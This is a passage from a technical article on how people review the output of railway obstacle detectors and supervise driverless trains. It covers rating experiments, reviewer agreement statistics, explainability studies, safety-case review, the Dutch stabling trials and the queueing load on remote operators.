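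The choice of footage can affect these ratings, which matters to anyone who uses them as evidence. If two equally good detectors each miss one person in ten, but reviewers see the first on footage of station platforms and the second on staged scenes with people on the track, the first could score far higher. A developer could cause this difference by accident by using whatever footage was available.

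A related experiment suggests that people focus on position even when the AI's task is to judge danger. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025), 33 lay people rated a simulated AI that classified railway scenes as dangerous or not and showed similar images to explain its decision. They rated the AI 62.8 when these images closely matched the scene. The rating fell to 39.9 when the person's relation to the track varied in the images, but only to about 55 when the person's action varied.

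The participants' own opinion of the danger affected their ratings even more. With closely matching images, they gave the AI about 87 to 91 when they agreed with its decision and about 33 to 41 when they didn't. People often disagree about what is dangerous, so two reviewers can give very different scores to the same result.

Neither study shows how much the instructions matter. To find out, a researcher could show the same sequences to two groups, ask one to judge only detection and the other to judge the danger of each mistake, and compare the scores. If position affected both groups' scores equally, the participants would be rating something other than what they were asked to rate.

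### What the scenes leave uncertain

The effect of visibility is hard to separate from that of distance. People who look tiny are usually far away, so the train may still have time to brake when it gets closer. Participants could therefore rate the detector less harshly for missing them because the danger is lower, rather than because they are hard to see.

The order of the images also makes the 12.3-point difference harder to interpret. People tended to look small at the start of a sequence and larger towards the end, so a hard-to-see miss often meant that the detector found someone late, while an obvious miss often meant that it lost someone it had already found. Part of the difference may reflect dislike of this erratic behaviour.

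Müller describes the results as highly replicable, and the tables from the three experiments agree closely. But all three used the same scenes and the same hard-to-see misses, so the agreement shows only that new participants respond in the same way to the same 48 sequences. Most of the sequences came from RailGoerl24's single location, and the experiments don't show whether the results would hold on other lines, at night or in snow.

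The findings of "no difference" need more caution than the large effect of position. According to the journal version, Müller chose 33 participants to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect with a partial eta squared of 0.2, which explains a fifth of the variation left after other effects are removed. The paper calls this effect small, but by the usual conventions in psychology it is large. The experiments could therefore have overlooked a modest difference between three missed images and ten.

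The hand-made marks let Müller choose whom the detector missed, but they were simpler than a real detector's output. Each person was either marked or not, with no confidence score. Real detectors also produce boxes that flicker, drift or cover only half a person, and reviewers may react to these in ways the experiments couldn't show.

### Would professionals rate differently?

The people who review a real detector will know more about AI or railways than Müller's participants did, and Müller thinks they would probably give very different ratings. AI experts might pay more attention to what the detector can do, while railway experts might focus even more on danger. Neither Müller's experiments nor the two later Dresden studies (one by Müller, one by Müller and Klausing) can test these predictions, because all of them used lay people.

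Training might not remove the effect. Müller cites decades of psychological research in which instruction and training often failed to eliminate people's biases. The participants in these experiments had also watched a short video that clearly explained the detector's task, though this is much less than professional training.

Train drivers know what makes a situation dangerous. A driver might forgive a detector for missing a track worker who has clearly seen the train, but not for missing a child beside the line. Drivers would judge danger better than the lay participants did, but their ratings could be even further from a simple count of misses.

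Müller cites her earlier work with Schmidt, which found that experts from different disciplines can judge the same technical system very differently. If an AI specialist gives a detector 80 points and a railway engineer gives it 40, the average of 60 reflects neither opinion. The specialist may have rated how many people the detector found, while the engineer may have considered what would have happened to the people it missed.

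## Setting up a human review of detector results

Reviewers may answer different questions, so a review needs a procedure that shows what each reviewer judged and how reliable those judgments were. The steps below draw on experimental findings and on good practice, meaning sensible methods that lack experimental support for this kind of review.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. Ask about detection and danger separately | Experiments show that people mix the two; the remedy is good practice |
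| 2. Choose the sequences | Experiments show that scenes and format change ratings; the selection rules are good practice |
| 3. Fix the scale | Good practice |
| 4. Choose reviewers from several fields | Interviews with train drivers, and good practice |
| 5. Have them judge alone first | Good practice, with indirect support from an experiment |
| 6. Plant known errors | Good practice |
| 7. Measure agreement | Standard statistics |
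| 8. Settle disputes | Good practice |
| 9. Record the reasons | Experiments show that free comments leave out important influences; the form is good practice |

### Preparing the review

For each sequence, reviewers record in separate fields whether the detector marked everyone it was supposed to mark and what would have happened to anyone it missed or found late. The fields are separate because the lay people in Müller's rating experiments let a missed person's position affect their judgement of detection. Separating them may not prevent this, so the organisers can check by including pairs of sequences in which the missed person is equally visible but stands on the platform in one and on the track in the other. If reviewers notice the miss on the track but overlook the one on the platform, danger is still influencing their answers about detection.

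Reviewers should judge footage of a train's whole approach, since a single image can't show whether the detector found someone in time. The organisers choose the sequences before they see the detector's results, and set quotas for distance, light, posture and position. Otherwise, too many easy platform scenes could make the detector look better than it is. The set should also include a random sample of ordinary operation, because people who pick only hard cases tend to pick the difficulties they already know about. If the reviewers' conclusion changes sharply when the organisers swap in footage from another line, the first set was too narrow.

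The order of viewing also matters. Müller first showed participants each sequence without marks, at half a second per image. This lets reviewers look for people before the detector's marks direct their attention. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) cites research on visual inspection in which people relied too much on a system's highlights and overlooked targets the system had missed.

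For the scale, the organisers need to describe what each value means. The 100-point slider in the rating experiments had labels only at its ends. That suits an experiment on what influences people, but in an approval file nobody could tell what a 60 meant. Detection needs no slider, because reviewers can note which people the detector missed and in which images. A short scale is enough for the outcome:

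| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The error does not change how the train reacts |
| B | The train reacts later but still stops before reaching the person |
| C | The train sounds its horn but cannot stop in time |
| D | The train does not react before it reaches the person |

Reviewers record false alarms separately, as either needless horn signals or needless stops. To test the scale, the organisers can show ten sequences twice without telling the reviewers. If a reviewer chooses B the first time and D the second, either the reviewer has not understood the descriptions or the descriptions are too vague.

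The reviewers should come from AI, rail operation and safety engineering, and none of them should have built the detector. An AI specialist may recognise a pattern in the detector's misses, and a safety engineer knows which hazards it is supposed to control. A driver has the knowledge of how people behave near trains that Müller and Schmidt documented. Each field needs at least two reviewers, because with only one driver, for example, nobody can tell whether an unusual rating reflects the profession or the person.

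### Judging alone, with some errors planted

Each reviewer completes the whole set before seeing anyone else's answers, because a reviewer who knows that a senior engineer has called a sequence harmless may stop looking and miss a problem they would otherwise have noticed.

The experimental support for this step is indirect. *Primers or Reminders?*, by Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, studied whether colleagues' visible comments could bias 85 software developers who reviewed code. In an accompanying psychological experiment, about 70 per cent of the participants were prone to availability bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily. This makes it plausible that colleagues' comments influence reviewers, but it doesn't show that they would spoil a review of railway images. Still, having reviewers judge alone takes little extra effort, and the agreement figures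 in step 7 are not very informative without it.

To test the reviewers, the organisers plant errors by taking sequences in which the detector found everyone and removing some of the marks by hand. Reviewers know that the set contains planted errors but not where they are. If a reviewer finds 17 of 20 planted misses, the catch rate is 85 per cent, but with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 62 to 97 per cent. By the 3/*n* rule, even a reviewer who finds all 20 might overlook up to 15 per cent of such misses.

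The planted misses have to resemble real ones, including cases where the missed person is small, crouching or half hidden. Reviewers who catch every planted miss but overlook real ones that are discovered later have probably learned to recognise the editing. The set also needs sequences known to be free of errors, or a reviewer could score perfectly by rejecting everything. After the review, the organisers remove the planted errors from the detector's results.

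### What 80 per cent agreement means

Suppose an AI specialist and a train driver have each given 100 sequences an overall verdict, as well as answering the two questions.

| | Driver accepts | Driver rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialist accepts | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| AI specialist rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 80 sequences, but because both accept most of what they see, they would often agree even if neither looked at the images. If each accepted 80 per cent at random, they would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, giving 68 per cent agreement by chance.

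Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With only 100 sequences, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.13 to 0.62, so the two reviewers probably agree more than they would by chance, but may not agree much more.

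Kappa also depends on how many sequences should be rejected. If the reviewers had both accepted 40 and both rejected 40, and again disagreed on 20, agreement would still be 80 per cent but kappa would be 0.60. A fixed pass mark for kappa would therefore favour some test sets over others. The organisers should publish the whole table alongside kappa. In the original example, the table shows that the reviewers agreed on only 10 of the 30 sequences that at least one of them rejected, and those 30 matter most for safety.

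The 70 sequences that both reviewers accepted are worth checking again too. If every rejection was right, the driver and the specialist each found 20 faulty sequences, 10 of which the other also found, so each seems to catch about half. If they also overlook faults independently, the set contains about 40 faulty sequences. Together they found 30, which leaves about 10 among the 70 that both accepted. The true number may be higher, because some faults are hard for anyone to see and both reviewers will tend to overlook the same ones. If the estimate of 10 is right, a third reviewer who checks 20 of the 70 at random should find about three faulty sequences.

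With two or more reviewers from each profession, the organisers can also compare kappa within and between professions. Two drivers who agree with each other but not with two AI specialists are probably applying a different standard. If the drivers also disagree with each other, the instructions are a more likely cause.

### Settling disputes and recording reasons

The next step is to find out why the verdicts differ, which is easier because the reviewers answered the two questions separately. Suppose that in 4 of the 20 disputed sequences, one reviewer didn't notice that the detector had missed an object. Checking the image labels settles these cases. In the other 16, both reviewers noticed the same error but disagreed about how dangerous it was.

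A calculation can resolve many disputes of this kind. Suppose a train is travelling at 60 km/h when the detector first marks a man on the track 150 metres ahead. The driver rejects the sequence, while the specialist accepts it because the detector found the man from far away. If the brakes take one second to act and then slow the train by 1 metre per second every second, the train needs about 156 metres to stop. It would hit the man at roughly 12 km/h if he stayed where he was, so the outcome is C and the driver is right.

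Other disputes depend on what a person might do next. If the detector keeps losing track of a child at the platform edge, no formula can predict whether the child will step off. A third reviewer who hasn't seen the earlier verdicts can judge the sequence, and then all three discuss it. If they still disagree, the rejection should remain an open item in the hazard record until someone produces new evidence, because averaging the verdicts would hide the disagreement.

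The organisers keep the reviewers' original answers alongside the final ones. If nearly every dispute ends in acceptance, or in favour of the same senior person, the discussion is probably pressuring reviewers instead of informing them. If the reviewers change the instructions, for instance by adding a rule about late detections, they need a new set of sequences to test whether agreement has improved, because they already know each other's opinions on the old set.

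Reviewers also write down the reasons for each verdict. Free-text comments aren't enough, because participants in Müller's rating experiments seldom mentioned danger even though it strongly affected their scores. A form can have fields for the person concerned, the images with the error, the outcome category, the main reason, and any later change of mind. To test the record, a colleague can try to predict the verdicts from the reasons alone. If the predictions are often wrong, the record is missing something important.

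### What saliency maps can tell a reviewer

A reviewer who sees only the detector's marks can't tell why it found one person and missed another. Explainable AI (XAI) methods are meant to show how a model reached its result. The most common ones for images are saliency maps, which colour the areas that most influenced the network's output. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* includes a saliency map for a picture that a network classified as a train. The strongest colours are on the bogie, the frame that carries the wheels.

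This kind of map could help a reviewer notice that a network responds to orange safety vests rather than to the people wearing them. That would be a serious finding, because the detector may then miss people in ordinary clothes.

Müller reviewed 68 studies of whether such maps improve people's performance, and 47 of them included a comparison without maps. The maps helped in at least one respect in 26 of these 47 studies, did harm in 14 and made no difference in 33. These add up to more than 47 because a study could find different effects in different conditions. Müller did not exclude studies for poor methods, and almost half of the 68 reported no statistical analysis. The counts also don't show how large the effects were.

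Whether maps helped depended most on the task. They rarely helped people classify images themselves, even when the people were doctors or sonar experts. They were most consistently useful for finding faults in a model, which is closer to a safety reviewer's job. In two studies, participants who saw maps were less likely to recommend a biased model for sale, although they did not reject it completely. Maps worked best when the fault was that the network relied on the wrong part of the image. They did not help people understand why a network confused two similar classes, because the maps for correct and incorrect answers looked almost the same.

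The review also describes several ways in which maps mislead people:

- When a map highlights sensible areas, people tend to conclude that the AI is right, and may then accept its mistakes.
- AI developers sometimes stopped looking for further faults once a few maps had revealed an apparent problem.
- Doctors who saw maps sometimes diagnosed a disease in healthy patients.

It would therefore be sensible for reviewers to record their verdict on the detector's results before seeing any maps. They can then use the maps to investigate the misses. Müller's review can't show whether this order works better, and only about 6 per cent of its studies used AI experts.

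### Concept-based explanations

A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but not what the network recognised there. A concept-based explanation tries to show what it recognised, often by presenting other images or image details that activate the network in a similar way. For example, if a network has classified a man on the track as being in danger and the explanation shows five other people on tracks, the network may have learned something relevant. Images of five men in blue jeans would suggest that it has learned the wrong thing. In the studies that Müller reviewed, maps combined with concepts were more helpful than maps alone, though researchers often designed those comparisons to show the advantages of a new method.

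A network that has learned "person on the track" should respond to people who walk, stand or kneel there, so a good explanation should show some variation. In the 2025 study of 33 lay people who rated a simulated AI's judgements of danger, Müller also tested whether people recognise such variation as harmless generalisation. Each participant judged 60 images covering six situations, from walking on the tracks to sitting on a platform bench. Each image came with a coloured highlight over the relevant people and five image details that supposedly showed what the AI had seen. Participants stated whether the decision was correct, rated the AI from 0 to 100, named the concept and explained their rating.

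The table uses the example of a person walking on the track. The ratings are averages over all six situations.

| Type of concept | What the five details showed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation to the track | People walking in various places | 39.9 |
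| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans | 31.9 |

Participants reliably rated the AI lower when it ignored the track or picked out clothing. But they did not distinguish a harmless generalisation from a consistently wrong action, and they rated both below a precise match. Only about 37 per cent of the names they gave the generalised concepts mentioned an action, so some participants may not have noticed the actions. In their reasons, participants complained that the details were too imprecise or too varied, but never too precise.

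The result is less damning than it appears. Someone standing on the track is in much the same danger as someone walking there, so the wrong action was a fairly minor mistake. The instructions also let participants decide how to weigh the explanation against the decision, and Müller suggests that teaching them why generalisation is valuable might change their ratings.

Müller and Klausing came closer to testing that idea. In an instruction video, they warned 59 lay participants that overly similar explanation images raise doubts about whether an AI will cope with new scenes. The participants then rated a simulated AI in 128 trials. For a given feature, either all five of its explanation images matched the original or only two or three did.

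| Feature | Rating when all five images matched | Rating when the feature varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the track | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The background was irrelevant to the danger, so a careful reviewer should have preferred it to vary. A background that repeats in every image suggests that the AI relies on where the pictures were taken. The difference of 1.4 points instead favoured the same background, though it could be due to chance. Of the 59 participants, 40 showed no clear preference, 14 preferred the same background and only 5 preferred a varied one.

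In some combinations, participants even gave higher ratings to explanation images that showed the fault. When the images got the person's distance and direction wrong but kept the action, participants rated them higher if the background stayed the same. An AI that recognises the location and ignores where people are has learned a shortcut, and it may fail on any other line. Railway detectors are at realistic risk of learning this shortcut because so many of the available images of people on tracks come from a single test site.

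This seems to conflict with the finding that saliency maps help people detect faults. Müller and Klausing point out that earlier studies of concept-based explanations used faults that were easy to isolate, such as a watermark on an X-ray image. Their own participants had to notice a repetition across five full scenes and conclude that it was bad. With a real network the repetition would be even subtler, and might consist only of sunny weather or rural surroundings. If reviewers suspect a shortcut, testing the detector on footage from another location is more reliable than their impression of the explanations.

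### The case for explanations, and what XRAISE has found

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by seven employees of the train manufacturer Alstom, argues that engineers should use explanations to check what a model has learned before it enters service, to understand individual results afterwards, and to look for the cause of an incident. Railway companies already use such methods for models that recognise trackside signals or classify damage to wheels. The paper also says explanations are necessary to comply with the EU's AI Act. That argument is premature for train detectors, because the Act's duties on human oversight don't yet apply to them directly.

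The same paper describes explanations added after training as "a representation of the model's reasoning, not the reality", and warns that they can mislead when several inputs are closely related. According to the paper, an explanation is for now fully trustworthy only if the model is simple enough to understand on its own, such as a small decision tree. Such models can handle some railway functions, but none can reliably recognise people in camera images. An explanation of a detector can therefore suggest what to test next, but a safety case shouldn't rely on it as proof.

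The two concept studies and the review of saliency maps are part of XRAISE, the DZSF project behind the rating experiments. XRAISE also supported the driver interviews and the *RailGoerl24* dataset. According to TU Dresden's *New project* (2023), XRAISE's central question is how people can be sure that a system is not "falsely overconfident" when the technology rules out the usual evidence.

So far the project has shown more about how reviewers can go wrong than about what would help them. Its experiments used lay people and simulated AI, and its interviews with professional drivers did not include a detector. The obvious next experiment would give qualified assessors the results of a real detector with known faults, give half of the assessors explanations as well, and count how many faults each group finds.

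### Reviewing the safety case itself

The results of the review go into the safety case, where people judge a written argument instead of images. Confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information in favour of what one already believes, is a particular problem here because the people who write a safety case are trying to show that their system is safe. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. The problem is older than learned detectors, since railways have used safety cases for many years.

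*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which concerns the most advanced general AI systems, expects other biases to play a part, including overconfidence, groupthink, undue respect for authority, and anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first figure they hear. As a remedy, it proposes dividing the work between developers, who make the strongest case they can, and a separate search for defeaters, which are pieces of information that cast doubt on part of the argument.

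*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. Suppose the safety case claims that reviewers catch at least 95 per cent of the detector's misses. A *rebutting* defeater gives a reason to believe the claim is false, for example that reviewers overlooked 6 of 20 planted misses. An *undercutting* defeater gives a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false. For example, reviewers may have found all 20 planted misses, but if all the missed people were standing in plain view, the test doesn't show whether reviewers would catch harder cases.

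A more thorough method is to write a countercase, an argument that the whole system is unsafe. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends searching for defeaters throughout development and recording them in the safety case, much as engineers record hazards. It considers competent outside reviewers a good defence against confirmation bias but notes that they usually join only occasionally, mostly towards the end. By then, a flaw in the choice of test images could set a developer back months, which makes it harder to admit.

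Practitioners already use some of these methods. In the interviews for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), every participant named review as a way to gain confidence, and 12 (63 per cent) had used counter-arguments. Several had reservations about review, and one was uneasy about how much people trust it. According to the study, a long list of defeaters can also create false confidence if many of them are ordinary claims reworded as defeaters. For example, a team might list "the camera could lose power" and dismiss it by pointing to the backup supply, without challenging anything difficult.

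Lists of typical flaws can help reviewers look beyond their own specialty. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts defeaters from published safety arguments into seven broad categories. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for each defeater, because engineers describe defeaters inconsistently and often don't document them. They tried the cards on two case studies from different fields, which shows that the format is usable but not that it helps reviewers find more flaws.

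The review depends on having suitable people. Practitioners interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) named a shortage of experienced staff among their main difficulties. A railway that needs somebody who understands both safety cases and neural networks will have even fewer candidates.

The evidence for these methods consists mostly of interviews, examples and expert opinion. *Safety Cases* treats it as an open question how far, and in what circumstances, safety case methods meet their intended needs. An assessment body could gather some evidence by planting errors again, this time in the argument. It could remove the evidence for one claim in a finished safety case, replace a set of test images with an unsuitable one, and give the altered copy to reviewers who haven't seen the original. The share of flaws they find would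 give some indication of how reliable their approval is.

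## Supervising driverless trains in service

Unlike a reviewer, who can replay images as often as necessary, a remote operator may have only seconds to understand what a train has done. The most detailed recent evidence on this work comes from trials in the Netherlands between June and September 2025. The railway NS and the manufacturer CAF ran a converted regional train on the eight kilometres between Hengelo and Enschede, with an operation centre in Utrecht, 116 kilometres away.

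### After the train has braked

On AutomatedTrain, a person in the control centre decides whether a stopped train may restart. The Dutch train described in *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) can continue without anyone's approval. When its detector no longer registers an obstacle, the order to stop stays in force for a short time and then lapses.

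Letting the train restart automatically saves the operator work, but the train then depends on the detector both to stop and to restart safely. If it stops for a man who then falls between the rails, the detector may no longer register him, and the software will treat the track as clear. A person who had to approve the restart might have seen him fall.

The Dutch train also stops when the detector isn't working properly. The detector works in cycles of a tenth of a second and reports a failure if a cycle passes without new sensor data or a result. The train then applies the full service brake and can't move until the detector recovers. It responds the same way when its position is unreliable, because it could then misjudge where an obstacle is.

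*Control centre development for Automatic Train Operations* describes how operators diagnose a fault from a distance, try to clear it, and drive the train remotely if necessary. In the Dutch trials, an operator in Utrecht could pull a brake lever, wait for the train to stop, then switch to remote driving and carry on. The operator could also take over remotely after a fault had caused the train to stop itself.

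### Monitoring, authorising and driving

An operator may watch a train that drives itself, authorise a stationary train to move, or drive a train themselves. None of the Dutch reports sets a maximum video delay for these jobs, so the requirements below are partly inferred from what each job involves.

| Job | Video delay | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Under a second if the operator is expected to brake; several seconds if the operator only checks the train's status | Sharp enough to show a person beyond the braking distance |
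| Authorising a movement | A few seconds are tolerable while the train stands still, if the picture is current when the operator decides | The whole area the train will enter, including the space just in front of the coupling |
| Driving remotely | 150 to 200 milliseconds worked in trials at up to 125 km/h | Wide and zoomed views, with accurate signal colours and no flicker |

False alarms most often require an operator to authorise a movement, the job that researchers have studied least. *Teleoperation in Rail and Tram Systems* (Nick, Kluy and Deml, 2026) reviewed 20 publications. Nine focused on remote driving and eight on supervision, but none covered operators who help the automation make a decision without taking over the driving, as remote staff do for some driverless cars.

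The evidence on remote driving is better. *Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (Braakman, Lammers et al., 2026) reports 92 runs over about 750 kilometres, with a safety driver on board. The remote drivers were qualified train drivers who had never driven remotely before and had three training runs each. They quickly learned to accelerate and brake, but found it hard to judge speed and distance. Several reached 132 km/h where the limit was 125, and some stopped more than 20 metres from the target.

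The cameras also made red and yellow signals hard to tell apart. One driver mistook a red signal for yellow just after being complimented on his progress, and the safety driver had to brake. The driver who made the mistake said afterwards that he had been overconfident. The report's summary lists this as the only safety intervention, but the results describe a second, after a driver failed to recognise a flashing yellow signal.

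At 125 km/h, a delay of 200 milliseconds adds about 7 metres to the stopping distance, which is small compared with the braking distance. Occasional peaks of 1.2 seconds add 42 metres. The train brakes automatically if the connection fails for two seconds, during which it travels another 69 metres. This happened repeatedly at one spot near Enschede on a day when a festival with 17,500 visitors overloaded the mobile network. The operator could therefore lose the picture just when crowds make people on the track more likely.

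### The stabling demonstration

The driverless part of the trials tested stabling, which means moving empty trains between stations and yards. The train had two sensor sets. One was a stereo camera, which estimates distance by comparing images from two lenses. The other combined lidar, a thermal camera, and short- and long-range cameras. The engineers used only the stereo camera to control the moving train because they considered the second set less reliable and wanted to concentrate on the whole operation.

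A neural network found people, trains, road vehicles and buffer stops in the images. The collision avoidance system then chose a reaction based on where each object was:

- On the track or within half a metre of it, an object made the train stop.
- Up to 1.5 metres from the track, it made the train slow down.
- If an obstacle came within 15 metres of the train, the system applied the full service brake directly.

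The train completed 49 runs totalling about 392 kilometres, in daylight and mostly dry weather. Early on, safety drivers had to intervene when the train approached obstacles, lost its position or failed to restart at a station. The report gives no figure for how often they intervened. After repairs, the collision avoidance system needed no more interventions. It stopped the train at least 15 metres from buffer stops and other trains, but it also reacted to passengers standing safely behind the platform line and, on curves, to trains on the next track.

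Braakman and colleagues report no missed obstacles in these tests. But they mention only "at least 10" moving tests with a mannequin, which took place at 20 km/h in good weather. Ten encounters without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The mannequin wore a reflective vest, as a yard worker would, so the tests provide little evidence about detecting trespassers in dark clothes. In a separate set of 600 images, the network missed some obstacles, mostly far away or in crowds.

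Range is the more serious limit. In standing tests, the stereo camera consistently detected the mannequin up to 50 metres away, and the second set of sensors did so up to 70 metres. The table uses the report's assumptions that the brakes take one second to act and then slow the train at 1.1 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Result if the train detects a person at 50 m |
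|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 20 m | Stops 30 m short |
| 34 km/h | 50 m | Stops just as it reaches the person |
| 40 km/h | 68 m | Hits the person at 22 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 247 m | Hits the person at 75 km/h |

Braakman and colleagues conclude that the system could cover speeds up to 34 km/h in good visibility, with no margin. Keeping the 15-metre safety distance would lower the limit to about 28 km/h. The train went much faster between stations, where the safety driver was the real protection against hitting someone. The report gives its top speed inconsistently, as both 80 and 125 km/h. Braakman and colleagues suggest considering 30 km/h on that stretch, which would make the service much slower.

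The project left out night running, severe weather and deliberate failures, the conditions in which an operator would have the most to do. The trials therefore show that the takeover works technically, but not how well an operator copes when several things go wrong.

### RemODtrAIn and the tests planned for 2028

A German project now under way combines remote driving with a detector trained by machine learning. According to DLR's *RemODtrAIn*, the project runs from October 2025 to September 2028 and has a total budget of 40 million euros. Railway Technology reports that the German economics ministry is providing 17 million euros in public funding. Siemens Mobility leads the consortium, which also includes Deutsche Bahn and several universities.

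The first use is in depots, where operators will drive an ICE 4 high-speed train remotely over a 5G network. One test site is the depot at Cologne-Nippes, according to DLR's *RemODtrAIn project launch*. TheRemODtrAIn announcement describes the AI-based detection as a support system, which suggests that the detection will help the remote driver watch the track rather than take over that task. A second train will test the radio link at Annaberg-Buchholz in Saxony.

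Siemens also plans to test the detector in daily operation on the Berlin S-Bahn, where scenes vary far more than in a depot. Testing and validation with vehicles are due in 2028, with certification to follow, so the project is unlikely to put an approved system into service before the end of the decade.

Global Railway Review reports that the consortium expects one operator to control several vehicles or switch between them. Even if each operator drives only one train at a time, remote driving could save the time that drivers spend travelling to distant yards. But Europe's Rail's *Analyses of data collected benefits and KPIs* (2026), an assessment of the Dutch and related trials, warns that remote driving can require more staff, which may cancel the benefit.

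### Vigilance, workload and the first few seconds

An operator who mostly watches trains run normally has little to do. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) predicts that this kind of supervision will expose staff to boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. The loss of skill matters because the operator has to drive only when the automation can't, which is usually when driving is hardest.

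In *Situation Awareness in Remote Train Operation*, Schackmann, Dreßler and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly people grasp a scene when a train sends a request for help. Their online experiment had 160 participants, including 28 train drivers. Each received eight requests, followed by ten-second videos of a remote operator's screens. The reason for the request appeared in the camera view, the train data or a message window, and participants had to find it within the first five seconds. On average they identified 5.3 of the eight reasons.

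In half of the trials, participants worked on a visual search task until the request came. This reduced their odds of finding the reason by about a third, so someone who would otherwise find 70 per cent of the reasons would find about 61 per cent. Surprisingly, participants answered more questions about the general situation correctly when they had the extra task. The task may have kept them alert while making it harder to switch their attention to the train in the first few seconds.

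Better alerts improved performance more than the extra task reduced it. When the request directed attention to the critical part of the screen, the odds of finding the reason more than doubled. A detector that stops the train for an object could direct attention in this way by showing the operator the relevant image with the object marked. However, the operator may then look only at the mark and overlook a person the detector missed. Schackmann and colleagues did not test this risk, because their alerts always pointed to the right place.

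Train drivers recognised no more reasons than other participants, though with only 28 of them the study could have missed a modest advantage. Everyone was new to the screens, and professional operators would improve with practice. However, the participants knew that each alert had a real cause. After weeks of false alarms, an operator may approve a restart after barely checking it, and none of these studies measured such over-reliance.

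The workload was above the level the questionnaire treats as ideal even without the extra task. Three of the Dutch remote drivers also reported a higher load from processing information. This load didn't fall during the day, so unfamiliarity with the system probably wasn't the main cause.

A remote driver supervising a train that drives itself can have even less time to react. Europe's Rail's *Results of remotely monitored stabling* (2026) describes a trial in which software read the signals and asked the remote driver to confirm or correct doubtful readings. The software could read a signal reliably only from 30 to 40 metres away. At 125 km/h, the driver had about one second to notice an error, enter the right colour on a keypad and confirm it. The trial's two drivers had experience with both systems but were still hesitant to supervise the train when it ran close to its safety limits.

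### Twenty trains and one operator

If one operator supervises 20 trains and each train stops unnecessarily once every two hours, the operator handles ten false stops an hour. If each takes three minutes to check and clear, the operator spends 30 minutes of every hour on them, not counting any real emergencies.

Even with half an hour free, the operator can't always attend to a train immediately, because it may stop while the operator is still dealing with another. If stops occur independently, there is a 39 per cent chance that another train will stop during the three minutes the operator needs for the first. In half of all stops, the operator will already be busy. The average wait before the operator looks at a train is 1.5 minutes, or 3 minutes for trains that have to queue.

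| Trains per operator | Share of the hour spent on false stops | Average wait before the operator starts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 50% | 1.5 minutes |
| 30 | 75% | 4.5 minutes |
| 40 | 100% | Grows without limit |

A real emergency waits in the same queue as other stops unless the operator can recognise it. The message "person on track" appears whether the detector has found a person or a bush, so the operator has to open each message to tell which it is. A second operator for the same 20 trains would reduce the share of stops that have to wait from one in two to about one in ten.

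Stops with a common cause are worse because the trains must wait in turn for the operator. If low sun makes five detectors falsely report obstacles at once, the last train waits 12 minutes. If all 20 trains stop, the last waits 57 minutes. By then, passengers may have opened the doors and climbed onto the track, creating the danger the detectors were meant to prevent. An operator therefore needs a plan for shared failures, such as letting all affected trains continue at walking pace with staff on board.

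Reducing false stops eliminates the queue but makes boredom a problem again. Tagiew cites a limit of one false emergency stop per 10,000 hours. At that rate, the same 20 trains would produce one about every 500 hours, and an operator who works 1,500 hours a year would handle about three a year. That operator would need regular simulator practice to remain able to handle a real emergency stop.

### Software that watches the detector

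A runtime monitor is software that checks, while the train is running, whether the detector can still be trusted. The Dutch train had the simplest kind, which checks that the equipment works and that data arrive on time. A camera with a dirty lens would pass this check because it still delivers ten images a second.

A monitor for unfamiliar images compares the current camera image with those used to train the neural network. It can, for example, represent each image as a list of numbers taken from inside the network and measure how far the current image's list is from those of the training images. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the monitor flags the scene as unfamiliar. Heavy snow might trigger it if the network was trained only on summer footage.

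Falling performance is harder to notice because the detector keeps no record of its misses. The digital map can reveal some of them, since it shows where fixed objects stand. Suppose the detector normally finds 98 per cent of buffer stops and signals from 70 metres away, and one morning it finds only 80 per cent. The lens may be dirty or there may be fog, and the train should slow down. The Dutch software can already compare the buffer stops it detects with the map, but it does this for positioning and braking, not to check how well the detector is working. Such a check can't prove that the detector is safe, because a detector that still finds every signal may have become worse at finding people.

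Unlike an operator, these monitors can examine every image from every train, and boredom doesn't affect them. The operator is still needed for tasks they can't do, such as phoning a station about a report of children near the line, or deciding that one train's fog warning is a reason to slow the ten behind it. But monitors also raise false alarms, which add to the operator's queue. It is therefore better for the monitor to slow the train automatically and notify the operator afterwards than to require a decision every time. The safe.trAIn project found that nobody has yet shown, for a railway detector, that such monitors reliably recognise unfamiliar scenes.

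### Can an operator prevent a collision after a miss?

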